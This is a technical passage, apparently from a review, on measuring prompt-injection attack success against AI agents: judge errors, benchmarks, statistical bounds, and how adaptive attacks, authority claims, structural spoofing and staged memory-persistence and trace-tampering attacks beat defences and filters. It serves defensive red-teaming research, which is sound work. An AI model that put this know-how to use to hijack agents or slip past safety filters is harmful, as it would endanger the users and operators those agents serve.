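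Two equally secure agents can also appear different even when the judge is equally accurate on both, so equal accuracy isn't enough to justify a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both agents, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASR is still 46% for one and 60% for the other, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. These figures are consistent with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first agent, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

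Judges seem to do much better when they can read what an agent did. *SynChain* (2026) tests agents that operate computers, and its judge read evidence of what happened during each run. Human reviewers who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96 of 100 runs. In the other four, the judge recorded a success and the humans did not. This is only one set of attacks, but the contrast with Gao's results makes sense because it is easier to tell whether an agent ran a command than whether a paragraph is harmful.

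A judge that guides an attacker can reasonably be more lenient than one that decides the final result. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10, with 9 or 10 if the agent has achieved the goal "or clearly will". Partial credit for near misses helps the search choose which payload to improve, but using these scores as the final result would count attacks that never finished.

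Attackers can also learn to exploit an automated scorer. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that one of their attacker models raised its score by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it. Language models tend to echo repeated text, so the higher score was a poor measure of the defence. To exclude such cases, the researchers checked every reported attack by hand.

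### AgentDojo and IPI Arena

Each AgentDojo scenario pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal. Damianakis and Psounis used version 1.2.2, which has 949 pairs, 560 of them in the office environment.

Papers that test on AgentDojo can use quite different sets of scenarios. *AutoDojo* omits the office environment, which leaves 389 pairs. Damianakis and Psounis used 97 pairs for Claude Haiku 5.5 to limit the cost. Nasr and colleagues used 80 and left out banking, which they considered less realistic. Damianakis and Psounis report that the office pairs are the hardest to attack, so leaving them out will tend to raise the attack success rate.

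IPI Arena, the indirect prompt injection arena, has 41 released scenarios: 18 on tool use, 15 on coding and 8 on operating a computer. Each starts partway through a conversation. A language model generates the tools' replies, so there is no lasting environment to inspect. Instead, a program checks the agent's tool calls, and a judge model assesses criteria such as whether the agent hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. Each scenario has up to four criteria, and an attack succeeds only if it meets all of them.

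An attack that gets an agent to send the attacker a file could count as a success in AgentDojo even if the agent then tells its user, but not in an IPI Arena scenario that requires concealment. In their runs, Damianakis and Psounis used Qwen3.6-35B as the target, attacker, tool simulator and judge. Using one model for these roles saves money, but if the model misinterprets a situation, the error could affect several parts of the test at once.

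The same scenario can be scored under two success rules. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, participants had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's. For the main results, the researchers counted only the attacker's task, as they did for their automated attacks. They also found that AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes failed, and had people rule on participants' appeals.

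### Three success rates

Let s(i, j) be 1 if attempt j on scenario i succeeds and 0 if it fails. With N scenarios and k attempts on each:

ASR per attempt = (sum of all s(i, j)) / (N × k)

ASR@k = (number of scenarios with at least one success in the first k attempts) / N

The *ASR per scenario* is ASR@k at whatever budget the tester allowed. GPT-Red's 84% and AUTOPI's 70.6% are both rates per scenario.

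The ASR per attempt also depends on when the tool stops. Suppose every attempt succeeds on five scenarios and no attempt succeeds on five others. If the tool makes 100 attempts on each scenario, half of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If it stops at the first success, it makes one attempt on each of the first five scenarios and 100 on each of the others, so the rate is 5 / 505, or about 1%. ASR@100 is 50% in both cases.

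In a public competition, the success rate per attempt also depends on who takes part. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition broke every challenge, but in one challenge only 0.2% of submissions against an undefended GPT-5 Mini succeeded. A defence called Spotlighting, which marks part of the text to help the model tell trusted from untrusted content, appeared to make Gemini 2.5 Flash less secure. With Spotlighting, 43.7% of submissions succeeded, compared with 28.8% without it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but skilled participants may also have made a larger share of the submissions against the defended model.

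### What a hundred failures can show

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. An attacker who can make 100 attempts therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The tester can rule out success rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, because at a 3% rate, 100 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%). But the true rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate another 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

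If all n independent attack attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this rule to show how quickly the number of attempts needed grows as the success rate to be ruled out gets smaller. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 299 failures without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. The result applies only to attacks like those in the test, however many the tester runs.

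Similar payloads provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 100 payloads consist of ten wordings of each of ten attacks, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides 100 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The test then provides as much evidence as roughly 53 independent attempts, and the upper limit rises from 3% to between 5% and 6%.

A judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, at random, it has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 failures. A tool that makes up to 100 attempts per scenario and stops at the first recorded success would therefore report most fully resistant scenarios as broken.

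*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this kind of inflation in tests of chatbots. It used 6,642 human labels to check judges' verdicts on five attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries many variations of a prompt, appeared to be the strongest attack but was the weakest after correcting for the judge's precision. Verdicts that several judges agreed on could still be wrong, because the judges often made the same mistakes. The paper recommends collecting several recorded successes for each case instead of stopping at the first.

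Its main finding, that judges do little better than chance, may not hold for responses in general, because the researchers labelled only those that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most of the obvious refusals, which a judge would probably classify correctly.

### Why adaptive attempts are not independent

The formulas assume that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before. An adaptive attacker's chance may rise as it learns or fall if it gets stuck on a poor idea. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial. An agent that survives 100 linked attempts has survived one campaign, so a tester needs many fresh campaigns to estimate how often a campaign succeeds.

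Jain and colleagues measured the effect of this learning in their benchmark, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. An attacker model had up to 15 rounds to break a target. It saw the target's earlier replies, but the target started afresh each round. Three models each played both roles, with five contests for each scenario and pairing, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each round.

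| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues reports attack success rates of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, slightly higher than the 7.9% to 16.8% in the later paper. Both versions report 0% to 1% for the first round. The three models would have looked almost perfectly secure in a test that stopped there. The rates were still rising when the contests ended.

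If each of the 15 attempts succeeded independently at the first-round rate of 0.3%, attackers would win about 5% of contests, less than half the observed 11.4%. But the first-round rate is based on only three successes, so the true rate could be high enough to explain the full 11.4%. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence that history helps attackers. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no history won none.

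The attack success rate (ASR) here also depends on the unit counted. Attacks succeeded in 11.4% of contests, but each scenario appeared in 45 contests, and attacks succeeded at least once in 15 of the 21 scenarios, so the ASR per scenario is 71%. The average also hides large differences between scenarios. In a larger follow-up, attackers extracted a previous user's secret from Opus in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 3 of 60. They used forged review scores to persuade Gemini to accept a paper in 26 of 60 contests, and Opus in none.

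A failed campaign is evidence of an agent's strength only if the campaign would probably have succeeded against a weaker agent. To check this, Kaur recommends running the same attacker on a model known to have the weakness being tested. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. It fails against 90% of strong agents but only 10% of weak ones, so a failure is nine times as likely against a strong agent and is good evidence of strength. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of strong agents, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong agent (15% versus 10%) and is much weaker evidence.

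### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences and found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others filter suspicious text or use a hidden test to detect interference. Nasr and colleagues chose a suitable attack for each defence from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 participants. On AgentDojo, the success of these attacks depended on the underlying model. The language-model search had up to 800 attempts per scenario.

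| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed payload | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed payload | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
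| Model Armor filter | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed payload always fails against the GPT-5 Mini agents, including the undefended one, so its results can't be used to compare them. The search succeeds against each of them in about half of the scenarios or more. This is strong evidence that a zero on a fixed test doesn't prove an agent is secure. Most of the defences still lowered the search's success rate, with PIGuard reducing it from 75% to 49%.

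Protect AI appears to make GPT-5 Mini slightly easier to attack, but the two rows cover different scenarios. The filter removed some of the secrets that attackers wanted because it mistook them for attacks. This made stealing those secrets impossible, so Nasr and colleagues excluded those goals from the calculation for Protect AI. They also didn't test defences such as CaMeL that fix a plan before reading untrusted text, because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. The findings therefore apply to the kinds of defence they tested, and both models in the table are now old.

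On 29 scenarios that both the search and the human participants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% within 800 attempts, while the participants collectively broke all 29. Comparing these figures exaggerates the advantage of an individual human tester, because the human figure combines the efforts of many people, usually up to several hundred per scenario, while the search ran once on each. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

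### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and each measures it accurately. They found that a published comparison of jailbreaks clearly failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for one method and 31% for another, but the first method sampled 392 responses to each request and chose the most promising, while the second got only one. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 independent tries 98% of the time.

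As the simplest possible baseline, they then sent unaltered harmful requests to an old Llama 2 model 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the success credited to clever attacks may therefore come from making many attempts.

Reporting the number of attempts is still not enough, because attempts can differ greatly in how much computing they use, as AUTOPI's and PIMiner's do. Two of the three methods compared with AUTOPI also trained or built a strategy library before the test, and Damianakis and Psounis counted that preparation toward the budgets. A tester therefore needs to report both the number of attempts and the computing used, including any used in preparation.

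The choice of attacker model can matter as much. In Jain and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 14.3% of contests when the attacker was another copy of itself and 2.9% when the attacker was GPT-5.4.

The attacker's knowledge of the defence also affects the success rate. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against MELON on Llama 3.3 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details of how it worked.

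The target's set-up needs the same care. When Jain and colleagues let the target remember earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, and in 31 of 54 when it started afresh each time. The memory may have helped the target recognise repeated attempts. An attacker who can open a new session after every failure avoids being recognised this way.

Safeguards outside the model also differ between tests. Gray Swan relaunched its public testing platform in October 2026 with a contest in indirect prompt injection. Its chief executive told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that models on the public platform have guardrails, but some models in private tests do not. Guardrails could therefore explain a lower success rate on the public platform than in private tests.

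### Breaking each stage and completing the chain

A tester can record how far an attack got as well as whether it succeeded. *Not an A11y* (2026), which tests agents that operate Android phones, records separately whether the agent adopted the planted instruction in its reasoning, memory or plan, whether it took any unauthorised action, and whether it completed the attacker's goal. An agent that only quotes the instruction in a summary hasn't adopted it. An agent that opens the phone's settings and then gets lost has taken an unauthorised action, but the attack as a whole has failed.

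Anyone measuring an attack's success at a given stage should also confirm that the attack reached that stage. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed payloads at five positions in an agent's sequence of steps. In ten of the 20 scenarios, the attack succeeded only at the first position. Some of the user's tasks needed only a few tool calls, so the agent could finish before it reached the later payloads. These results therefore don't establish that agents become more resistant as they work, since the agent may not have read the payloads that failed.

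Testing stages separately can give much higher success rates than attacking the whole chain. Suppose a chain has three stages, each attempt at a stage has a 10% chance of success, and all attempts are independent. A tester who makes 20 attempts at each stage has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of breaking any given stage and a 68% chance (0.88³) of breaking all three. An attacker who has to start again after every failure has a 0.1% chance (0.1³) of completing the chain on each attempt, and only a 6% chance of completing it at least once in 60 attempts.

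The 68% figure applies to an attacker who can save progress, for example by planting a memory on Monday and repeatedly trying to trigger it later in the week, while the 6% figure applies to one who must start over after each failure. Testing stage by stage finds weaknesses much faster, but reporting only that result would greatly overstate the danger from an attacker who must start over.

A payload that worked once may also fail the next time. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests against the same targets, and 67% of the replays succeeded. If a tester joined three saved payloads that each worked two times in three, the whole chain would succeed about 30% of the time, even if no stage interfered with another. To measure the chain's success rate, the tester has to run it repeatedly from a clean start and check each time whether the final action took place.

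## Measuring how many kinds of attack were tested

A tool can break most of a benchmark with one idea. Climbing the Hill, the reinforcement-learning tool that outscored AUTOPI, broke 87.4% of AgentDojo's scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B with 100 attempts at each. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the successful payloads and found a claim of authority in over 99% of them and an argument that the agent was obliged to act in 95%. PIMiner's three most-used techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes.

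Tools rewarded only for success tend to produce this kind of repetition. This matters a lot to a developer who wants to know what else would break an agent, though little to someone who only wants to show that the agent can be broken.

### Why the weakest class matters most

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a robust agent has to resist all of them. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best possible attacker who may use only techniques from class c. If a test covers only some of the classes, then

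lowest R(c) among the tested classes ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes.

The two sides are equal only if the test includes the weakest class or one equally weak. Otherwise the test overstates the agent's robustness.

Suppose an agent survives in 90% of scenarios against social engineering, 80% against obfuscation and 40% against structural spoofing. A test that omits structural spoofing would give a worst-case survival rate of 80% instead of 40%. Even 40% may be too high, because a real attacker can choose a different class of attack for each scenario. The three classes succeed in 10%, 20% and 60% of scenarios, so if no two succeed in the same scenario, the agent survives in only 10%.

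Damianakis and Psounis cite a real case from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a set of tool-use scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts in 60% of cases, but withstood an attacker restricted to one technique, a form of structural spoofing, in only 36%. If the general attacker could also use that technique, it can't have explored spoofing very thoroughly. Someone who could use both methods would break at least the 64% of scenarios that the spoofing attacker broke, so the model's survival rate against them is at most 36%.

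Defences can be uneven in the same way. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the PromptGuard filter on a small model, Qwen3-4B, against five kinds of fixed attack, with 420 attempts of each. Two kinds never succeeded and a third succeeded once. The other two succeeded 84 and 131 times. A developer who tested only the first three would have thought the agent almost immune.

### Technique coverage

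*Technique coverage* is the share of a taxonomy's categories in which at least one attack succeeded:

coverage = (number of categories with a success) / (number of categories in the taxonomy).

A tester can calculate this measure for classes, techniques or sub-techniques. The example below uses a made-up taxonomy of five techniques and two attackers that each break six of ten scenarios.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
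|---|---|---|
| Successes with an authority claim | 6 | 2 |
| Successes with fake formatting | 0 | 2 |
| Successes with encoding | 0 | 1 |
| Successes with a fictional frame | 0 | 1 |
| Successes with a forced response format | 0 | 0 |
| ASR per scenario | 60% | 60% |
| Technique coverage | 1/5 = 20% | 4/5 = 80% |

If the developer taught the agent to ignore false claims of authority, attacker A's payloads would all stop working, while four of attacker B's could still succeed. The ASR alone does not show this difference.

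Coverage counts each technique once, however often it works, so an attacker with 96 successes from authority claims and one from each of the other four techniques would score 100%. He and colleagues, the separate team that built ASPIRE, therefore also report how evenly the successes are spread. One of their measures is the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σp², where p is each category's share of the successes. It gives the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different categories. The index is 1 − (0.96² + 4 × 0.01²), or about 0.08, for the lopsided attacker, compared with 0.72 for attacker B.

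Low coverage is also ambiguous because it can result from a narrow test or a strong agent. AUTOPI tries all 34 PIATLAS techniques in its sweep, but its successes against Claude Haiku 5.5 covered only 9, mainly because the model resisted nearly every attempt. Testers should therefore report which techniques the tool tried and which worked.

### Wide coverage with a lower success rate

The table gives results for AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B. Damianakis and Psounis gave the rival tools as many attempts as time and computing power allowed, so some success rates are higher than in the comparison at equal cost. AutoDojo's rate again excludes the office environment.

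| Tool | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOPI, sweep and reworking | 42.9% | 31 | 78 |
| PIMiner | 65.4% | 22 | 48 |
| Climbing the Hill | 87.4% | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 38 |
| AUTOPI, reworking the seed | 68.2% | 20 | 35 |
| Fixed seed | 10.4% | 5 | 5 |

AUTOPI's sweep covered 91% of the techniques, and no rival tool covered more than 65%. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios with ten fewer techniques. AUTOPI's two strategies show the same trade-off between techniques covered and scenarios broken. Reworking the seed covered fewer techniques than any rival, and 99% of its successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques.

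AUTOPI's sweep succeeded with 31 of the taxonomy's 34 techniques, and at least one rival tool succeeded with each of the other three. Every technique in the taxonomy can therefore break this model in at least one scenario, which no single tool would have shown.

The results on Haiku 5.5 warrant more caution. AUTOPI's successes covered five of the six classes, compared with four for Climbing the Hill, two for PIMiner and one for AutoDojo. The abstract's figure of 25% to 400% higher class coverage for AUTOPI comes from these counts. But each tool broke only four to six scenarios, so one more success could have changed the comparison noticeably.

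ASPIRE counts its triples instead of techniques. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the share of executed tests that succeed. He et al. ran it with only the exploring component, with only the exploiting component, and with both.

| Search | ASR | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

The exploit-only search had a higher ASR than the explore-only search but found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. The setup partly limited its range, because it could work only on candidates from ASPIRE's initial survey of the agent. The combined search may also have been able to run more tests than either component alone, because each component can propose up to eight per round.

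ASR and coverage can also disagree about which defence is best.

| Defence | ASR, AgentDojo | ASR, AgentDyn | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 89 |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 84 |
| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 78 |

PIGuard lowered the ASR most on both benchmarks, but MELON removed the most vulnerabilities. A developer who looked only at ASR on AgentDojo would have concluded that MELON was nearly useless. Each of ASPIRE's six injection methods still succeeded at least once under every defence.

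Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, ASPIRE's successful attacks involved 60 of the 61 tools that bring outside content into the agent. They also triggered 25 of the 27 tools that can change something in AgentDojo, but only 27 of 63 in AgentDyn, whose tasks involve longer sequences of dependent steps. He and colleagues attribute the gap to the steps an agent must complete before it can use those tools. The tools that weren't triggered aren't necessarily safe, because an attack that stalled before reaching them would not have tested them.

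### The PIPETTE study

Developers reuse successful attacks as training data, so a tool that keeps finding the same attack might also produce a weaker defence. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that when a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, it is fair to wonder how many were really the same attack.

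He, Wang and colleagues compared two attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. On paper PISmith is formidable. *PISmith* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.95 against GPT-5-nano, on which every fixed attack failed. The comparison had three steps:

1. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working payloads. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282, even though its settings gave it twice as many attempts.
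2. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They trained further copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to do what it would have done had the injection not been there.
3. They attacked every copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using one fixed attack and two adaptive searches that had played no part in the training. The searches had about 250 attempts per task. Each copy's score is its result against whichever of the three attacks did best.

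The researchers repeated all of this with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the best attack hijacked. The last column is for attacks collected by PIPETTE, their own system.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
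| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows. In the first row the results were 47.5% and 27.5% (19 tasks against 11), but the others differ by only one or two tasks. Even the first difference falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. The Llama rows provide little evidence about size, because the two collections there were almost equal (1,783 and 1,671 payloads). The evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material therefore comes mostly from one comparison. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that, on Qwen3-4B, two-thirds more attacks brought an improvement of one task at most.

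He, Wang and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because fixed attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. This avoided making hundreds of attempts on tasks that might be impossible to attack. As Zorz notes, the results are a stress test on known weak spots. They don't estimate how often attackers would succeed across the whole benchmark.

Sheer size was not the problem either, since PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest of the three, at 8,299 payloads, and gave the best results. PIPETTE differs in what it rewards. A language model describes how each successful payload redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The system condenses these descriptions into 32 basic strategies, and another model estimates how fully the known strategies explain a new payload, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker then gets an extra reward,

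success × (1 − share explained).

A payload gets extra reward for originality only if it works, and a working payload that uses a familiar strategy gets almost none. The system rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a new strategy soon counts as familiar and loses most of its extra reward.

To test their explanation of the results, the researchers used the same score to measure how well the strategies in each collection explained a set of attacks that none of the tools had seen. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stagnated or drifted down from early in training, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits the idea that the older tools kept adding copies of what they already had. But nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgement, and PIPETTE was trained on a reward built from that score. The researchers don't claim that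 low coverage alone caused the weaker defences, and they acknowledge that the tools sampled attacks differently.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion. Adding attacks that clustered around two templates to an agent's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

PIPETTE also includes its own method for training the defender, which teaches the agent to check whether a tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. With both halves of the system in use, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models. The adaptive searches succeeded more often, but still far less often than against the original models.

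| Model | Tasks hijacked before training (of 40) | Tasks hijacked after PIPETTE (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 | 4 |

These figures are for the stronger of the two searches. The attacker was a small model with 4 billion parameters, so a better one might well break more.

Qwen3-4B also remained useful, completing 65% of ordinary tasks after PIPETTE's training and 62% before. Fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut Llama's completion rate from 40% to 15%, so its low numbers came with a loss of usefulness. PIPETTE did make Qwen3.6-27B somewhat less useful. Under one search, the model finished the user's task in 35 of the 40 attacked cases, down from 39.

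### How attackers game measures of wording

RL-Hammer and PISmith both had safeguards against repetition, but these measured how varied the text was, not how many kinds of attack it contained. RL-Hammer can reward payloads for sharing few word sequences or for being far apart in an embedding model. The RL-Hammer paper reported that the attacker met these targets by changing the case of letters, rephrasing, or putting irrelevant text in front of the same attack. PISmith gives a bonus for less predictable word choices but shrinks it once attacks succeed often enough, so the safeguard weakens when the attacker has found an attack worth repeating.

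Such measures also pick up irrelevant differences. Two payloads with the same strategy can look unrelated because one mentions a bank account and the other a calendar. Counting the attack techniques avoids this, since adding capital letters or padding to an authority claim doesn't change the technique.

Counting techniques also has a weakness, because one payload can use several. On AgentDojo, payloads from AUTOPI's sweep received about two sub-technique labels each, while those from the rival tools received five or six. Every label counts toward coverage, even though the agent may have responded to only one of the techniques. An attacker could therefore raise its coverage by adding unnecessary techniques to a payload that already works. To find out which techniques matter, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack.

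### Scoring a tool by the taxonomy that guided it

AUTOPI generates its attacks from PIATLAS, and its coverage score counts PIATLAS categories. A high score could therefore mean only that the tool followed its list. Damianakis and Psounis recognise this circularity and ran several checks.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each successful payload three times, without knowing which tool had written it or which technique the tool intended, and a label counted if at least two of the three agreed. Of the payloads that succeeded during AUTOPI's sweep, 73% showed the intended sub-technique, so the score isn't simply a restatement of the instructions. The labelling model's safety filter blocked some requests, which slightly disadvantaged two rivals. It removed 10% of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, but at most three scenarios from any AUTOPI run.

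A tool with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so the next check compared the same number of successes from each tool. The researchers also measured diversity without a taxonomy, by masking the attacker's goal in each payload and calculating the average distance between the payloads' embeddings.

| Check | AUTOPI's sweep and reworking | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
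| Techniques in 98 successes, AgentDojo | 22.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| Techniques in 132 successes, harder AgentDojo scenarios | 26.0 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Average distance, 98 successes, AgentDojo | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Techniques in 8 successes, IPI Arena | 8.8 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

AUTOPI keeps its lead on the harder scenarios, which are those that the fixed seed did not break, and this holds with both embedding models. Across all the AgentDojo scenarios, its lead shrinks from nine techniques to between two and three, and PIMiner's payloads are more varied when measured with the second embedding model.

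On IPI Arena, AUTOPI's rivals are well ahead of it. Damianakis and Psounis attribute this to the small sample, in which tools that combine techniques collect labels faster. The tools rank in the same order on AgentDojo when its results are cut to eight successes, and AUTOPI takes the lead there only from about 60 successes. The explanation is plausible, but IPI Arena is too small to show whether AUTOPI would overtake its rivals there too.

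AUTOPI's attacks therefore seem more varied on AgentDojo, but by a smaller margin than the counts of 31 and 22 techniques suggest. None of the checks can reveal a technique that PIATLAS leaves out, and distances between embeddings can be gamed in the way RL-Hammer's designers saw. Scoring all the tools with a taxonomy that guided none of them would be a fairer comparison. A more practical one would be to train agents on equal numbers of attacks from each tool and see which agents best resist new attacks. Damianakis and Psounis leave that experiment to future work.

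## A stage-by-stage testing tool and what its results show

AUTOPI and its rivals attack an agent in a single step, however many techniques they try. LAAF, which Atta and colleagues published in March 2026, attacks one stage at a time. It combines 49 techniques with the six stages of the LPCI lifecycle, and it starts each stage with variants of the payload that worked at the one before. In its main test it broke 25 of 30 stages (83%), but that test was much less like a real multi-stage attack than this description suggests.

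### Six components and a seeding rule

LAAF runs a loop with six components:

1. The *payload generator* picks techniques from the list and builds payloads.
2. The *stage engine* takes the target through the six stages in order, with a different system prompt for each.
3. The *attack executor* sends each payload to the target and retries if the connection fails.
4. The *response analyser* classifies the reply as executed, blocked, ambiguous or empty.
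5. The *results logger* records every attempt.
6. The *mutation engine* turns a successful payload into a batch of variants for the next stage.

At each stage, LAAF tries payloads until one works or it runs out of attempts. It alters earlier payloads by fixed rules and mixes in some unrelated ones, so that it doesn't spend every attempt on variations of a poor starting payload. It then moves to the next stage, even if no payload worked.

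LAAF has no attacker model. AUTOPI and PAIR have a language model read the target's response and write a new payload, but LAAF changes its payloads based only on how many attempts have failed. It therefore takes little compute to run, but it can't adapt the next payload to the reason the last one failed.

Atta and colleagues justify the seeding rule on the grounds that a real attacker would build on whatever has already worked. That is plausible, but the LLMail-Inject competition showed that wording that helps at one stage can hurt at another, so whether seeding helps has to be tested.

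### Twenty-five broken stages

Atta and colleagues ran LAAF three times on 9 March 2026 against five models, accessed through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. LAAF could make up to 100 attempts per stage. The table shows how many attempts it needed at each stage in the main run, with a dash where all 100 failed.

| Stage | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o mini |
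|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 39 | 59 | – | 33 |
| Injection | 1 | 24 | 18 | 1 | – |
| Trigger execution | 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 97 |
| Persistence | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Evasion | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Trace tampering | 1 | 7 | 26 | 19 | 28 |
| Stages broken | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The other two runs broke 26 and 25 stages, for a mean of 84%. Atta and colleagues call this the breakthrough rate. It is ASR@100 calculated over stages instead of scenarios.

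The main run made 903 attempts across all five models in about 65 minutes, at an estimated cost of under a dollar. A developer could afford to repeat such a test before every release.

The newest of the five models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was more than a year old at the time of the test, and Claude 3 Haiku dated from March 2024. Atta and colleagues limit their results to the exact versions they tested. The results are of little use for judging current models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted nearly all of AUTOPI's attacks.

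The overall rate varied less between runs than the rates for single models. GPT-4o mini lost five stages in the first run, four in the second and three in the third, a range of 33 percentage points, although the abstract says that no model varied by more than 17 points between runs. One stage can also change a model's risk rating. In the main run, Gemini and Mixtral lost all six stages and were rated "critical", while Llama lost five and was rated "high". In the first run, Llama lost all six and the other two lost five each, so the same rule would have rated Llama "critical" and the other two "high".

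### What breaking a stage meant

Atta and colleagues sent each payload straight to the model through its chat interface. No agent in this test had a memory or a document store, so they used the system prompt to describe the situation, for example that the model's memory had just been restored. They call this the study's major limitation. The results show how a model responds once this kind of payload is in its context, but not whether the payload would have reached it.

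A test like LAAF's skips the step where an agent stores a memory or refuses to, so it can miss most of the agent's protection. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, resisted false memories mainly by refusing to store them.

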